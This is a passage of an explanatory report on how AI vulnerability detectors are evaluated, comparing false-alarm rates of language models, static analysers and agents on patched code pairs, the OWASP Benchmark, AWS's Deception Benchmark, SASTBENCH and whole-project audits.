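The sixth set contains 5,705 pairs, but most models were tested on a sample of 1,000. Half of that sample came from vulnerabilities reproduced by running the code. The other half relied on information in commits and CVE entries. The researchers drew 200 pairs from each published set, except for one that has only 33.

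Every model received the same instruction to act as a security analyst and to begin its answer with a verdict line, either "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", followed by a short justification. The researchers asked about each function three times and took the majority verdict. They never showed a model both versions of a function together.

Their table of outcomes for the 1,000-pair sample gives the figures below. The two "flagged" columns come from adding the relevant outcomes.

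| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | Pair-correct | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 78% | 57% | 25% | 0.217 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71% | 55% | 18% | 0.158 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 84% | 72% | 17% | 0.126 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 56% | 21% | 0.095 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 84% | 11% | 0.092 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 Coder | 51% | 45% | 10% | 0.068 | 0.52 |
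| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76% | 73% | 8% | 0.026 | 0.61 |

GPT-5.2 narrowly has the highest F1 of the seven, but it labels 84% of repaired functions vulnerable. It ranked first or tied for first on F1 in five of the six sets, and never ranked above fifth on pair-correct in any of them.

The same pattern holds for the seven models as a group, so choosing a model by its F1 would mostly mean choosing the one that raises the most alarms. Over the 42 combinations of model and test set, F1 had a rank correlation of +0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, and +0.16 with pair-correct (confidence interval −0.16 to +0.46).

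The outcomes also show what Zitser and colleagues wanted to measure in 2004, which is how often a system that flags a vulnerable function then clears the repaired version. GPT-5.2 did so 12% of the time, Opus 4.8 25% and Grok 4.3 32%. These figures also need care, because the null model scores 1 − *p* on this measure and a model can improve its figure just by flagging less.

For 37 of the 68 models, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Their flag rates ranged from 3% to 100%, so some would overwhelm a maintainer with reports and others would produce very few, but none could distinguish broken code from repaired code. Seven models that their developers had tuned for security work scored between −0.03 and +0.04.

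Models do react to the code, though. In 64 of the 68 cases, a model gave the same answer to both versions more often than independent coin tosses would. Something in the code that both versions share, perhaps a risky-looking function call, seems to determine the verdict, and the patch usually doesn't change it.

This helps explain a puzzling result from Ding and colleagues, who found that GPT-4, when told to reason step by step, got 12.9% of PrimeVul's pairs right, against 22.7% for random guessing. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-4 is worse than chance at telling vulnerable code from repaired code. Random guessing often gives different answers to the two versions, and about half of those pairs are right by luck. A model that tends to give both versions the same answer gets fewer pairs right by luck, so the net score is the fairer comparison.

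Cichoń and Dmitruk checked whether their own procedure had produced the low scores. They had three other language models determine each answer's conclusion from its full text, instead of relying on the verdict line. The median change in pair-correct was 0.001, although GPT-5.2's score fell from 11% to 6% with one of these models as the judge. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit 32-fold changed its score by two percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

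The results are much less useful for ranking models. Only three of the 36 comparisons between adjacent models in the pair-correct rankings showed a statistically clear difference. The best open models, with 27 billion parameters, matched Grok 4.3.

### What the activations contain

A low score might mean that the function's text contains too little information to separate the two versions. To test this, Cichoń and Dmitruk used the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of these numbers, to score the vulnerable version higher than the patched one. They then tested the probe on projects that were not in its training data.

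The probe ranked 76% to 83% of pairs correctly, depending on the model. The researchers scored the written verdicts of six models the same way, counting ties as coin tosses, and got 50% to 57%.

Code length is a simpler explanation for that result than information the models encode but leave out of their answers. Patches usually add code, and the fixed version was longer in 87.5% of pairs. A rule that labels the shorter function vulnerable beats every probe. The researchers therefore looked at 564 pairs whose lengths differed by less than 5%. The probe still ranked a median of 78% correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier that counted words and symbols.

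On 125 pairs in which the patch had removed code, the probe's median fell to 55%, close to chance. The probe seems to have learned to recognise the kind of code that patches add, such as an extra length check. That is real information about the function, and the models' verdicts mostly don't reflect it, but it may not show whether a check is sufficient. The comparison also favours the probe, which was trained on labelled pairs and only had to rank two versions, while the models had to give an absolute verdict on each function.

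### Functions without their programs

All of these pairs are single C or C++ functions. The models could not open other files or run anything, even though some vulnerabilities depend on how the rest of the program calls the function. Nobody measured how well human experts do on the same pairs, so the best achievable score is unknown. The researchers used one prompt throughout, although wording can change how readily a model reports flaws. Most of the code was public before the models existed, so the fixes may have been in their training data. The paper does not cover newer models that Anthropic and OpenAI had released by the time it appeared.

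The 84% for GPT-5.2 also doesn't predict the share of functions it would flag in an ordinary program. Repaired functions have already had a vulnerability, usually because they do something risky, and a model would presumably flag a smaller share of routine code, such as date formatting.

More context seems to help. Yildiz and colleagues gave GPT-4o three tools, which listed the functions that call the one under test, listed the functions it calls, and fetched the source code of any of them. The pair-correct rate rose from 1% to 18%. Asking the model to solve the problem step by step, without tools, raised the rate to 15%, and the same request with the tools raised it to 19%. So the tools added about four percentage points when the model was asked to work step by step.

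Even with tools, the most common mistake was still flagging both versions, which most of the agents did on roughly 35–50% of pairs. Yildiz and colleagues noticed that models tended to over-analyse the checks added in the fixed version and speculate about ways around them.

A larger system may do much better. In their review of earlier work, Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a result of 64% on PrimeVul's pairs from several cooperating agents that first wrote down what the code was supposed to guarantee and then checked the function against that. No untuned model or system in the other studies got above about 22%.

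### AISLE's test on a FreeBSD repair

A public argument about a single patched pair brought the issue to a wider audience. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a limited-access model that had found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued later that month that much cheaper models could do a good part of the same analysis. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system that finds and patches vulnerabilities. The company gains if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model.

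The flawed function handles login credentials for network file sharing. It has a 128-byte buffer and uses the first 32 bytes for a header, which leaves 96. It then copies in a credential of up to 400 bytes from a network packet without checking that it fits, so an attacker can write up to 304 bytes past the end. Fort gave the isolated function to eight models, and all of them found the overflow.

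Chase Brower then pointed out on X that one of these models, GPT-OSS-20b, still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the patched function. Fort called this "a very fair test" and published a larger one on 9 April, with six models run three times each on both versions of the function. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable version, but also reported a vulnerability in 12 of 18 runs on the patched one.

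GPT-OSS-120b cleared the fixed function in all three runs, Qwen3 32B in two and Codestral 2508 in one. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 flagged it every time. Gemma 4 31B also raised a false alarm in its only recorded run on the fixed function.

The models' most common argument was the mistaken one that the credential's length might be negative. According to this argument, a negative length would pass the new check because it is smaller than 96, and the copying instruction would then treat it as an enormous positive number. This type of flaw does occur in C programs, but it can't happen here because FreeBSD declares the length as an unsigned integer, which is never negative. Even if the length were signed, C would convert it to unsigned for this comparison, so −1 would become 4,294,967,295 and fail the check.

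This was a fairly sophisticated misreading. The declaration is in a separate header file, so a model given only the function may not have had the type, but it could still have applied C's conversion rule. A maintainer who received such a report would have to find the declaration or remember the rule before rejecting it.

All 18 runs used the same function, so they are not independent tests, and another repair could have given a very different result. Still, the 67% rate is close to what Cichoń and Dmitruk later measured over 1,000 pairs for two of the same models (64% for GPT-OSS-20b and 72% for DeepSeek R1).

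Critics had a broader objection to Fort's original claim. Mythos had searched a whole operating system, while Fort's models received only the relevant function and were told that the length came from a network packet, which made the flaw far easier to find. Fort accepted that the results were an upper limit on what the models could do in an unaided search, and that the prompt had probably made them more likely to report something. But he replied that a well-designed system narrows the search in much the same way before using a model.

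The false alarms also undercut Fort's suggestion to run cheap models over everything, which he justified by saying that "a thousand adequate detectives" would find more bugs than one brilliant detective. If the models flag two thirds of clean code as vulnerable, somebody has to sort through a great many reports. Fort answered that this makes the triage stage around the model essential, since it must catch such errors before they reach maintainers.

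That may well be right, but the FreeBSD test measured only the models. With 100% sensitivity and a 67% false-positive rate, a flag multiplies the odds of a real flaw by just 1.5, so separating real reports from false ones would depend almost entirely on the filter. Fort gave no false-positive rate for AISLE's filter. He cited more than 180 externally validated CVEs across over 30 projects, which shows that the system finds real flaws but not how many false reports got through the filter.

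### When the model reports a different flaw

In the FreeBSD case, the models reported that the repaired flaw was still there, and Fort could show that they were wrong. But a model might instead report a different flaw in the same function. A test that records only "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable" will count that report as a false alarm even if the flaw is real.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond True or False*, dealt with this by scoring the explanation as well as the verdict. They collected 114 CVEs, each with a vulnerable and a patched version, and human experts confirmed the root cause of each. Ten models judged all 228 samples under two prompts and explained each answer. GPT-5 then compared the explanations with the confirmed causes. The researchers checked 400 of its decisions by hand and found errors in 1.5% of those it called a match and 9% of those it called a mismatch.

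When a function is vulnerable, a model gets credit only if it flags the function for the right reason. A correct verdict with the wrong explanation counts as a missed flaw. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged a vulnerable function but identified a harmless line as the flaw and described the faulty line as good practice, so a developer who followed the report would have left the flaw in place.

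The rule is lenient about patched code. Lu and colleagues can count an answer as a true negative even if the model flags the fixed version, as long as its explanation shows an understanding of the repair or raises a concern other than the repaired flaw. They reason that such an answer is not a false alarm about the target vulnerability.

Even with this leniency, the best model got both halves of a pair right, with correct explanations, less than 30% of the time. Together, the models gave 2,394 correct verdicts in 4,560 answers, an accuracy of 52.5% on a test where half the samples are vulnerable. Their average net score was therefore about 0.05, in the same range as many of the models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. Of the correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) rested on wrong reasoning.

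Two of the most frequent mistakes in the models' explanations were misunderstanding the logic inside a single function and arguing that code was vulnerable while ignoring evidence to the contrary, such as an existing check. The models invented variables or function calls less often. In the terms used earlier, misreadings outnumbered phantoms, at least for models that were given the code.

The lenient rule doesn't require anyone to confirm that the other concern is real, so a model could invent a new flaw in a repaired function and still get credit for a true negative. Anyone measuring how many false reports a system will send needs to count those invented flaws as errors.

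This lenient rule may have applied to few cases in practice. Lu and colleagues call such cases rare and mention 14. Their general definition of a match also excludes explanations that name a different cause from the confirmed one, which seems to rule out most reports of other flaws. The rule may therefore have applied mainly to models that described the repair correctly and then gave the wrong verdict.

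The strict half of the rule also means that some false reports are not counted as false positives. When a model flags a vulnerable function for a flaw that isn't there, the maintainer still receives a false report. Lu and colleagues record it as a miss, so it doesn't lower their calculated precision.

Asking a narrower question avoids part of the problem. In their second prompt, Lu and colleagues named the type of weakness and asked whether the function contained one of that type. Flaws of other types then don't count, so a "yes" about the fixed version is much more likely to be an error. Accuracy rose only from 51% to 54%. The prompt also gives the model a hint it would not have in a real search.

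The other option is to investigate every alarm on fixed code. GPT-5.2 raised about 840 such alarms on Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000 pairs. Checking them all at half an hour each would take one person more than ten working weeks for this model alone.

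## Test code written to be safe

Evaluators can avoid much of that checking by writing the clean code themselves. If they write a function so that no input can trigger a chosen flaw, they know before testing that any report of that flaw in the function is false.

### Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark

People who test static analysers used code written to be safe long before language models could read programs. One widely used collection is Juliet, which the US National Security Agency wrote and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distributes. It contains tens of thousands of small C, C++ and Java test cases, each with a flawed function and at least one safe counterpart.

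A flawed function might read a number from a network connection and use it as an array index without checking that it is within the array's bounds. One safe version uses a fixed, valid index instead and still has no check. Another keeps the network input and adds the check. A tool that flags every unchecked array access will wrongly flag the first safe version, and a tool that flags every use of network data will wrongly flag the second.

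Juliet suits language models less well than static analysers, because its functions have "good" or "bad" in their names and its comments point out the flaws. Static analysers generally ignore both, but a model reads them, so evaluators have to remove them first. *OpenAnt* (2026), a paper on an AI system for finding vulnerabilities, warns that artefacts in the OWASP Benchmark also let a model guess the type of flaw without analysing the code.

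The OWASP Benchmark comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit. Version 1.2 has 2,740 small Java web programs covering 11 types of flaw. 1,415 are vulnerable, and the other 1,325 are decoys, which look vulnerable but are safe. A tool's score is its true-positive rate (sensitivity) minus its false-positive rate, the same quantity as the net score for patched pairs.

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) of Monash University ran four static analysers on the benchmark with the tools' default rules. The scores below come from subtracting their overall rates.

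| Static analyser | Vulnerable programs flagged | Safe programs flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 97.0% | 68.2% | 28.8 |
| Semgrep | 90.4% | 74.8% | 15.6 |
| SonarQube | 95.6% | 94.6% | 1.0 |
| Joern | 8.2% | 7.2% | 1.0 |

SonarQube flags nearly every program and Joern flags almost none, so both are equally uninformative, and their scores correctly reflect that. The false-positive rates may be somewhat too high, because Xiong and Zhang apparently counted a program as flagged regardless of which type of flaw the alert named.

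### The list example, line by line

One decoy takes a value from a web request and later builds a database query by joining pieces of text. This seems to allow an *SQL injection*, in which an attacker supplies text that the database executes as part of the query. But the decoy first passes the user's input through a Java list, whose items are numbered from 0.

| Instruction | Contents of the list afterwards |
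|---|---|
| Add the word "safe" | "safe" |
| Add the user's input | "safe", input |
| Add the word "moresafe" | "safe", input, "moresafe" |
| Remove item 0 | input, "moresafe" |
| Read item 1 into the variable `bar` | input, "moresafe" |

The program puts `bar` into the query, and `bar` is always "moresafe". The removal moves the user's input from position 1 to position 0, which the program never reads. No request can change the query, so no injection is possible.

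Static analysers often get such code wrong because they don't track individual positions in a list. Once user input enters the list, they treat everything that comes out as user input. Xiong and Zhang give a similar example in which a program stores user input under one key of a lookup table and reads a constant from another key. CodeQL and Semgrep both wrongly reported that an attacker could inject a command.

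### Did cheaper models do better?

Fort gave the list example to language models and reported the results in the same April 2026 article as AISLE's FreeBSD test. The article mentions more than 25 models, and its appendix lists 33. By the appendix's grading, six clearly passed: Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-OSS-20b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1. Twenty failed, and the other seven gave inconsistent, borderline or unclear answers.

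Claude Sonnet 4.5 overlooked the effect of the removal and identified item 1 as the user's input. GPT-OSS-120b worked through the list but still reported the code as critically vulnerable.

Fort described the results as "close to inverse scaling", meaning that small, cheap models did better than large, expensive ones. The best evidence is that GPT-OSS-20b passed while the larger GPT-OSS-120b failed. Several expensive models also failed.

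The rest of the appendix fits the claim poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three of its runs, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three. o3 also passed all three, and o4-mini passed one. All three of Anthropic's small Haiku models failed, while the more expensive Opus models from version 4 onwards were at least borderline. Other small models failed too, including Gemma 4 31B, Codestral and the smallest versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek R1 is cheap to use but has 671 billion parameters, so its success is not evidence in favour of small models.

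Fort concedes that newer Anthropic models pass, but argues that the ability still appeared in small open models first. The dates don't support that either, since GPT-OSS-20b came out in August 2025, months after o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results do show that some cheap open models could do this when many expensive models couldn't. That is a more modest point, but it still helps AISLE's argument that the system matters more than the model.

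One snippet isn't enough to rank the models. Many of them ran only once, and the code was probably in their training data, as Fort says. On the repaired FreeBSD function, the two GPT-OSS models ranked in the opposite order.

The snippet is also an awkward example of safe code. o3 called it "safe by accident", since deleting the line that removes item 0 would make it exploitable, and a reviewer might reasonably want to know that. Some of the borderline answers mixed a false report of an exploitable SQL injection with good advice to build the query differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traced the value correctly but still opened with a warning of critical SQL injection, and whether such an answer passes depends on the grader.

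### Why easy safe code flatters a tool

The list example is a *hard negative*, meaning safe code that looks vulnerable. A test needs plenty of these because most safe code is easy to recognize as safe.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 safe functions. Nine hundred do tasks with no security risk, such as formatting dates, and a tool flags none of them. The other 100 build database queries or run commands safely, and the tool flags 60. Its false-positive rate is 6% overall but 60% on these hard negatives. Adding 9,000 more functions like the first 900 would lower the overall rate to 0.6% without any change to the tool.

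Both percentages are correct. The 6% would help predict how many false reports the tool produces on a whole program, if the test had the same mix of functions as the program. The 60% measures how well the tool can tell dangerous code from code that only looks dangerous. Any published rate needs to come with the proportion of hard negatives in the test.

### AWS's Deception Benchmark

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells security tools and access to many companies' AI models, released the Deception Benchmark, a large set of hard negatives, in 2026. AWS's *The state of AI for security* calls it the first benchmark to measure whether AI can tell real vulnerabilities from false alarms. That claim overlooks the OWASP Benchmark and much work on patched pairs.

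The set contains 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages, but only 9,695 count towards the score. The others are mixed in so that developers can't easily tune a system to the scored ones. AWS also keeps the labels private and scores submitted answers itself. About half the samples are safe.

In 6,988 of the scored samples, a subtle difference in the code separates the vulnerable and safe variants. For example, a safe web program might put user input into a database query through a *parameterised statement*, which makes the database treat the input purely as data. In the remaining 2,707, whether the program is safe depends on where it runs. The same code might let an attacker make the server send requests to internal machines in one deployment, while a network rule blocks those requests in another.

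AWS generated samples, tested them on leading models, discarded those that a model easily got right, and made the rest harder. The resulting error rates therefore can't be used to predict how often a model flags ordinary safe code. Any model used in this selection is also at a disadvantage compared with one that wasn't.

Twelve models answered in a single pass, without tools. The prompt was either a direct request for a verdict or a request for proof of an exploit. The table shows six of the models, with the net score calculated from the two error rates.

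| Model | Direct: safe code flagged | Direct: flaws missed | Direct: net score | Proof: safe code flagged | Proof: flaws missed | Proof: net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 0.53 | 24.9% | 16.8% | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 0.18 | 10.1% | 33.6% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 0.09 | 42.7% | 7.0% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 0.15 | 10.2% | 44.2% | 0.46 |
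| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 0.01 | 49.3% | 20.6% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 0.07 | 58.6% | 23.1% | 0.18 |

Publishing the two error rates separately makes the failures easy to see. With the direct prompt, Mistral Large missed nothing because it flagged almost everything, but its accuracy was only 52%. AWS considers a model unfit for production use if either error rate exceeds 10%, and no model met both limits with either prompt.

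Asking for proof did more than make the models cautious. Dropping some flags at random would shrink a model's net score towards zero, but all twelve models' scores rose. The models also missed many more real flaws, between 7% and 44%. GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse than the older GPT-5.4 with both prompts, so a newer model isn't necessarily a safer choice for this task.

With the direct prompt, most models had a precision in the mid-50s percent, which AWS describes as being as likely to be wrong as right. That is true only because half the samples are vulnerable, and precision would be far lower in real code.

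Several reviewers examine each sample's label without seeing one another's answers or the original reasoning. If they can't settle a disagreement, the sample moves to the unscored pool and nobody relabels it. A mistaken objection can therefore remove a good sample from the scored set but can't add a wrong label to it. The process repeats until reviewers contest fewer than 3% of the scored samples.

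This rule can't catch a mistake that every reviewer makes. It probably also removes some of the cases most like real disputes between maintainers and reporters. A human check of 100 random scored samples found no label errors, but the true error rate could still be about 3%.

### Letting a scanner choose the safe code

Evaluators can also collect hard negatives from real projects by taking code that has already triggered a scanner's false alarm. *SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) did this on a large scale to test AI agents that sort scanner warnings. Feiglin and Dar work at Rival Labs, part of a security company.

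The vulnerable cases are 299 CVEs published after February 2025, later than the training data of the tested models. The safe cases are warnings from the free version of Semgrep, run on the same projects as they stood before the fix. This set excludes warnings of the same type as the known vulnerability and any warning inside a function that had a known vulnerability. The remaining 2,438 entries count as false alarms. An agent can read the whole project before giving its verdict.

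Flagging every entry would give a precision of 10.9%, the base rate. Feiglin and Dar tested twelve combinations of model and agent, with precision ranging from 10.0% to 16.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest precision, using a prompt that drew on security expertise, and found 58% of the vulnerabilities. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 35% of the supposedly safe entries.

Those figures may be too pessimistic, because nobody checked each Semgrep warning by hand. Feiglin and Dar cite earlier estimates that 8–30% of such tools' warnings are real security problems. If even 8% of the 2,438 warnings were real, the safe class would contain about 195 vulnerabilities, compared with 299 in the vulnerable class. They argue that the true share is small, because they chose a simple scanner and filtered its results. They also checked a few entries that every model got wrong and found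 the labels correct.

Another weakness in the data, which may matter more, is that the vulnerable entries come from CVE records and the safe ones from Semgrep. A program might therefore learn to recognise the source instead of judging the code. To test this, the researchers trained five simple classifiers on a numerical summary of each entry. They scored each classifier by the correlation between its verdicts and the labels, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

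The classifiers scored between 0.15 and 0.26. Feiglin and Dar call that limited success and conclude that shortcuts are hard to exploit. But their best AI agent scored 0.148 on the full set, so every classifier at least matched it. Unlike the agents, the classifiers had training examples, and their scores come from a quarter of the data. Still, a vendor could outscore every agent in the paper by training a product on the public data, even if the product had no real ability to analyse code.

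### Filtering out false alarms, and real flaws with them

Xiong and Zhang tested whether AI could filter false warnings out of the scanner results on the OWASP Benchmark. Of the 1,325 safe programs, 1,303 (98.3%) had received a warning from at least one of their four static analysers. They gave the warnings and the code to three language models and asked whether each warning described a real vulnerability. They tested each model on its own and inside three agent frameworks.

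The best combination was Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, a framework that lets a model open files and run commands. It cut the false-positive rate to 6.3%, from 23.0% for the same model without an agent. The agent often succeeded by checking what the model alone had assumed. In one case, the model treated a value as user input, while the agent opened a helper class and found that the class always returned the word "bar". In another, the agent worked out that a condition was always true because it compared 232 with 200, so the branch containing user input never ran.

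Xiong and Zhang also ran the same agent on the vulnerable programs, because a filter that dismissed every warning would have cut the false-positive rate to zero. The agent wrongly dismissed 314 of the 1,411 cases it finished, or 22.3%. It gets about 71 points under the benchmark's scoring rule, compared with CodeQL's 29, but a team that let it delete warnings automatically would lose more than a fifth of the real flaws.

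The losses depended heavily on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting (attacker's script runs in a visitor's browser) | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Cookie sent without a security setting | 50.0% |
| Trust boundary violation (mixing trusted and untrusted data) | 77.1% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

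The agent could trace input from a web request to a dangerous instruction. It did much worse at judging whether an algorithm was too weak, and may have dismissed some warnings about weak algorithms as advice on good practice. This is partly a disagreement about the threat model, since a weak hash function matters for passwords but not for detecting accidental file damage.

Results on real code varied more. Xiong and Zhang took 50 CodeQL warnings from real Java projects and, mostly by hand, labelled 31 as false alarms and 19 as real. The paper highlights that agents identified up to 93.3% of the false alarms. GPT-5 achieved that figure with the OpenHands framework, but it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real problems on which it gave an answer, a count worked out from the published percentages. DeepSeek's model with the same framework dismissed none of the real problems but identified only 39%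 of the false alarms.

Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent did far better on 50 newer warnings from C and C++ projects. It identified 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of 28 true warnings. Some warnings were about issues such as unused variables, so the test didn't only measure how well it judged vulnerabilities.

### Safe behaviour confirmed by running it

There are other ways to label a hard negative besides reading code. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, studied software that lets AI agents run commands, write files and use other powerful functions. A scanner that looks only for such functions would flag all of this software.

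Cui reproduced 22 suspicious behaviours from 13 projects. One was a confirmed vulnerability and another was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 were *guarded non-vulnerabilities*, meaning that the behaviour occurred as expected, but a protection such as a list of permitted commands, or a limit on how people use the software, kept it from qualifying as a vulnerability. A tool that reported all 22 would have a precision of at most 9%. Cui did not choose the cases at random, so they can't be used to estimate how common such guards are.

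The label "reproduced" covers evidence of different strengths. If running the dangerous function would have caused harm, Cui could replace it with a harmless stand-in and record what the program tried to do. Of the nine test cases the paper describes individually, five used stand-ins. For the other four, Cui worked out the behaviour from the source code without triggering the effect. The label also holds only for the conditions tested, so a guard that stopped every command in the test might still let others through.

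### Small programs and real projects

Critics usually object that constructed code doesn't resemble real projects closely enough. *OpenAnt* cites earlier work in which detection accuracy was 10.5% higher on average on synthetic sets such as Juliet than on real code. Tools can also rank differently on the two kinds of code. With Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent was the best of the three frameworks on the OWASP Benchmark but identified the fewest false alarms among the 50 real Java warnings, though that sample is too small to settle the ranking.

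Constructed code also tends to be safe for different reasons than real code. In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) manually examined 500 of CodeQL's false alarms in real Java projects. About 37% arose because CodeQL missed a check or some other constraint on the program's path, which is roughly what the OWASP decoys test. Another 29% concerned code that runs only in a harmless setting, such as a test. In 28%, CodeQL misjudged who controls the data, for example by treating an administrator as an attacker.

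Those shares cover only the ten CodeQL rules that raised the most false alarms, with 50 examples from each, not false alarms in general. But in more than half of the examples, the code was safe because of facts about the project that a short program usually leaves out. AWS tried to include such facts in the deployment-dependent samples of its benchmark, and found that models did even worse on those samples.

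People often disagree about how to label real code. When two experienced programmers independently labelled the 50 C and C++ warnings for Xiong and Zhang, they disagreed on seven. They settled these by discussion, but a difference of two or three errors between tools on such a set could reflect the labellers' judgement as much as the tools' accuracy. In the list example, the code makes clear what goes into the query, so a model that reports user input reaching it is wrong, however unrealistic the program is. A correct answer is weaker evidence, since the model may do well only on short, tidy programs.

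A test program written to be safe is known to be free only of the flaw its author had in mind. Xiong and Zhang inspected safe programs from the weak-cryptography category that agents had wrongly flagged. All of them printed internal error details on the web page, which can reveal sensitive information to visitors, and the agents reported that leak as if it confirmed the cryptography warning. In seven of ten wrongly flagged cookie programs, the agents also argued for a flaw other than the one being tested.

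DeepSeek's model did worse when it had tools. In 145 cases it correctly judged a program safe on its own but called it vulnerable when working through SWE-agent, often after adding complaints about leaked error messages or missing cookie settings. The benchmark counts all 145 as false alarms, although some of the complaints may describe real weaknesses. Test designers could avoid much of this ambiguity by removing unrelated weaknesses from the safe programs first.

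## Agents that search a whole project, and the checks on their reports

In tests that use the OWASP programs or the patched pairs, a model has to give a verdict on every piece of clean code. An AI agent that audits a whole project instead gets a folder of source code and an instruction such as "find the SQL injection flaws". It chooses which files to open and reports only suspected flaws, so evaluators have to decide what to divide the number of false reports by to get a rate.

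### Per run, per file and per thousand lines

Suppose an agent raises a false alarm on one clean file in a thousand. In a project with 6,000 clean files, it will make about six false reports and has about a 0.25% chance of making none. In a project with 60 clean files, the same agent has a 94% chance of making none. A good result on a small clean target is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave on a large one.

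Running an agent several times can find more bugs, but it can also produce more false reports. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes the agent system the company uses to search its own code. A single run of the first version found only about half the bugs that several runs would have found. Ten runs over the 6,000 files would produce about 60 false reports if the agent made different mistakes each time, but still only six if it repeated the same ones.

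Real agents probably fall somewhere in between. In Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), three identical runs on one application returned 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. Semgrep sells static analysis, which returns the same results every time, so it has an interest in reporting this variation.

A per-file rate is easiest to interpret when a system reads every file. AISLE, the company behind the FreeBSD test, has published a simple scanner that does this. For each file, a model summarizes where untrusted data enters, then lists possible flaws and rates their severity. The scanner rechecks the more serious ones over several rounds, and a different model decides the unclear cases.

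*System Over Model, Tested*, by clearbluejar, describes one such test, in which Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scanned about 50 files (20,000 lines) of FreeBSD's networking code.

The scanner listed 157 possible flaws and kept 30 after its own rechecks. clearbluejar, who sells training in this kind of work, checked all 30 against the source code and found that 29 were false and one was a real defect, an unrelated deadlock. This is one person's judgement, but it gives a rough idea of how many false reports AISLE's published filter lets through with a small model, a figure missing from Fort's argument.

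Semgrep's study allows the same calculation for agents that choose where to look. It covered 11 Python web applications with about 7,000 files and 860,000 lines of code. Each agent searched each application once for each of six types of flaw, which makes 66 runs per agent.

| System | False reports | Per run | Per 100 files | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B in AISLE's scanner | 29 | 29 | 58 | 1.5 |
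| Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | 284 | 4.3 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Codex with o4-mini | 94 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The table isn't a ranking, because the code, languages and types of flaw all differed. "Per run" also has two meanings, since one run of AISLE's scanner looked for every type of flaw in 50 files, while one of Semgrep's runs looked for a single type in a whole application.

Dividing false reports by all the files in a project also makes the rate look low for an agent that reads few of them. If an agent opens 600 of 6,000 files and makes six false reports, its rate is 0.1% per file in the project but 1% per file it read. If it read every file, it could make about 60 false reports. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) claims that models working without help overlook up to 90% of a web application's endpoints, the addresses at which it accepts requests. Semgrep's product gives models a list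 of those endpoints, so the company has a commercial interest in the claim. Evaluators can easily log which files an agent opened and publish the number of files with the number of false reports.

A single wrong assumption can produce thousands of false reports. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the static analyser CodeQL on the video software GPAC and got 6,345 warnings about null pointers. They traced 4,827 of these to one convention in GPAC's code, which doesn't check the results of certain functions because they never return null. A maintainer who knew this could dismiss all 4,827, so the number of distinct mistakes is worth publishing alongside the number of false reports.

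### Five software updates with nothing to find

In *Patch2Vuln*, David and Gervais (2026) gave an agent the old and new versions of Ubuntu packages and asked it to work out which vulnerability each update had fixed. Twenty updates contained security fixes. The other five were clean controls with no security fixes, so any vulnerability the agent described in them would be a false report.

The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had only the compiled programs, with no source code, release notes or internet access. Conventional tools compared the two versions, ranked the functions that had changed and translated them into C-like code. The agent then wrote a first assessment, chose some small tests that ran both versions on malformed input, and revised its assessment based on the results. It had to label each update as one of six types of flaw or as "unknown".

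It answered "unknown" for all five controls. In 10 of the 20 cases with real security updates, it identified a function that the fix had changed, and in 11 it gave an acceptable label.

Some controls were harder than others. Two pairs, from tcpdump and Expat, were byte-identical, so the agent had no changes to misinterpret, although it could still have invented a vulnerability based on the package's name. The other three pairs contained ordinary maintenance changes, with 727 changed functions in WebP, 303 in OpenJPEG and 20 in zlib.

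"Unknown" is also an ambiguous answer, because the agent had no label for "no security fix". It answered "unknown" for at least eight of the 20 real security updates. For one of these, an update to the archive library libarchive, it found the right functions and described the change as hardening the parser, but still chose "unknown" because its tests hadn't shown any difference in behaviour.

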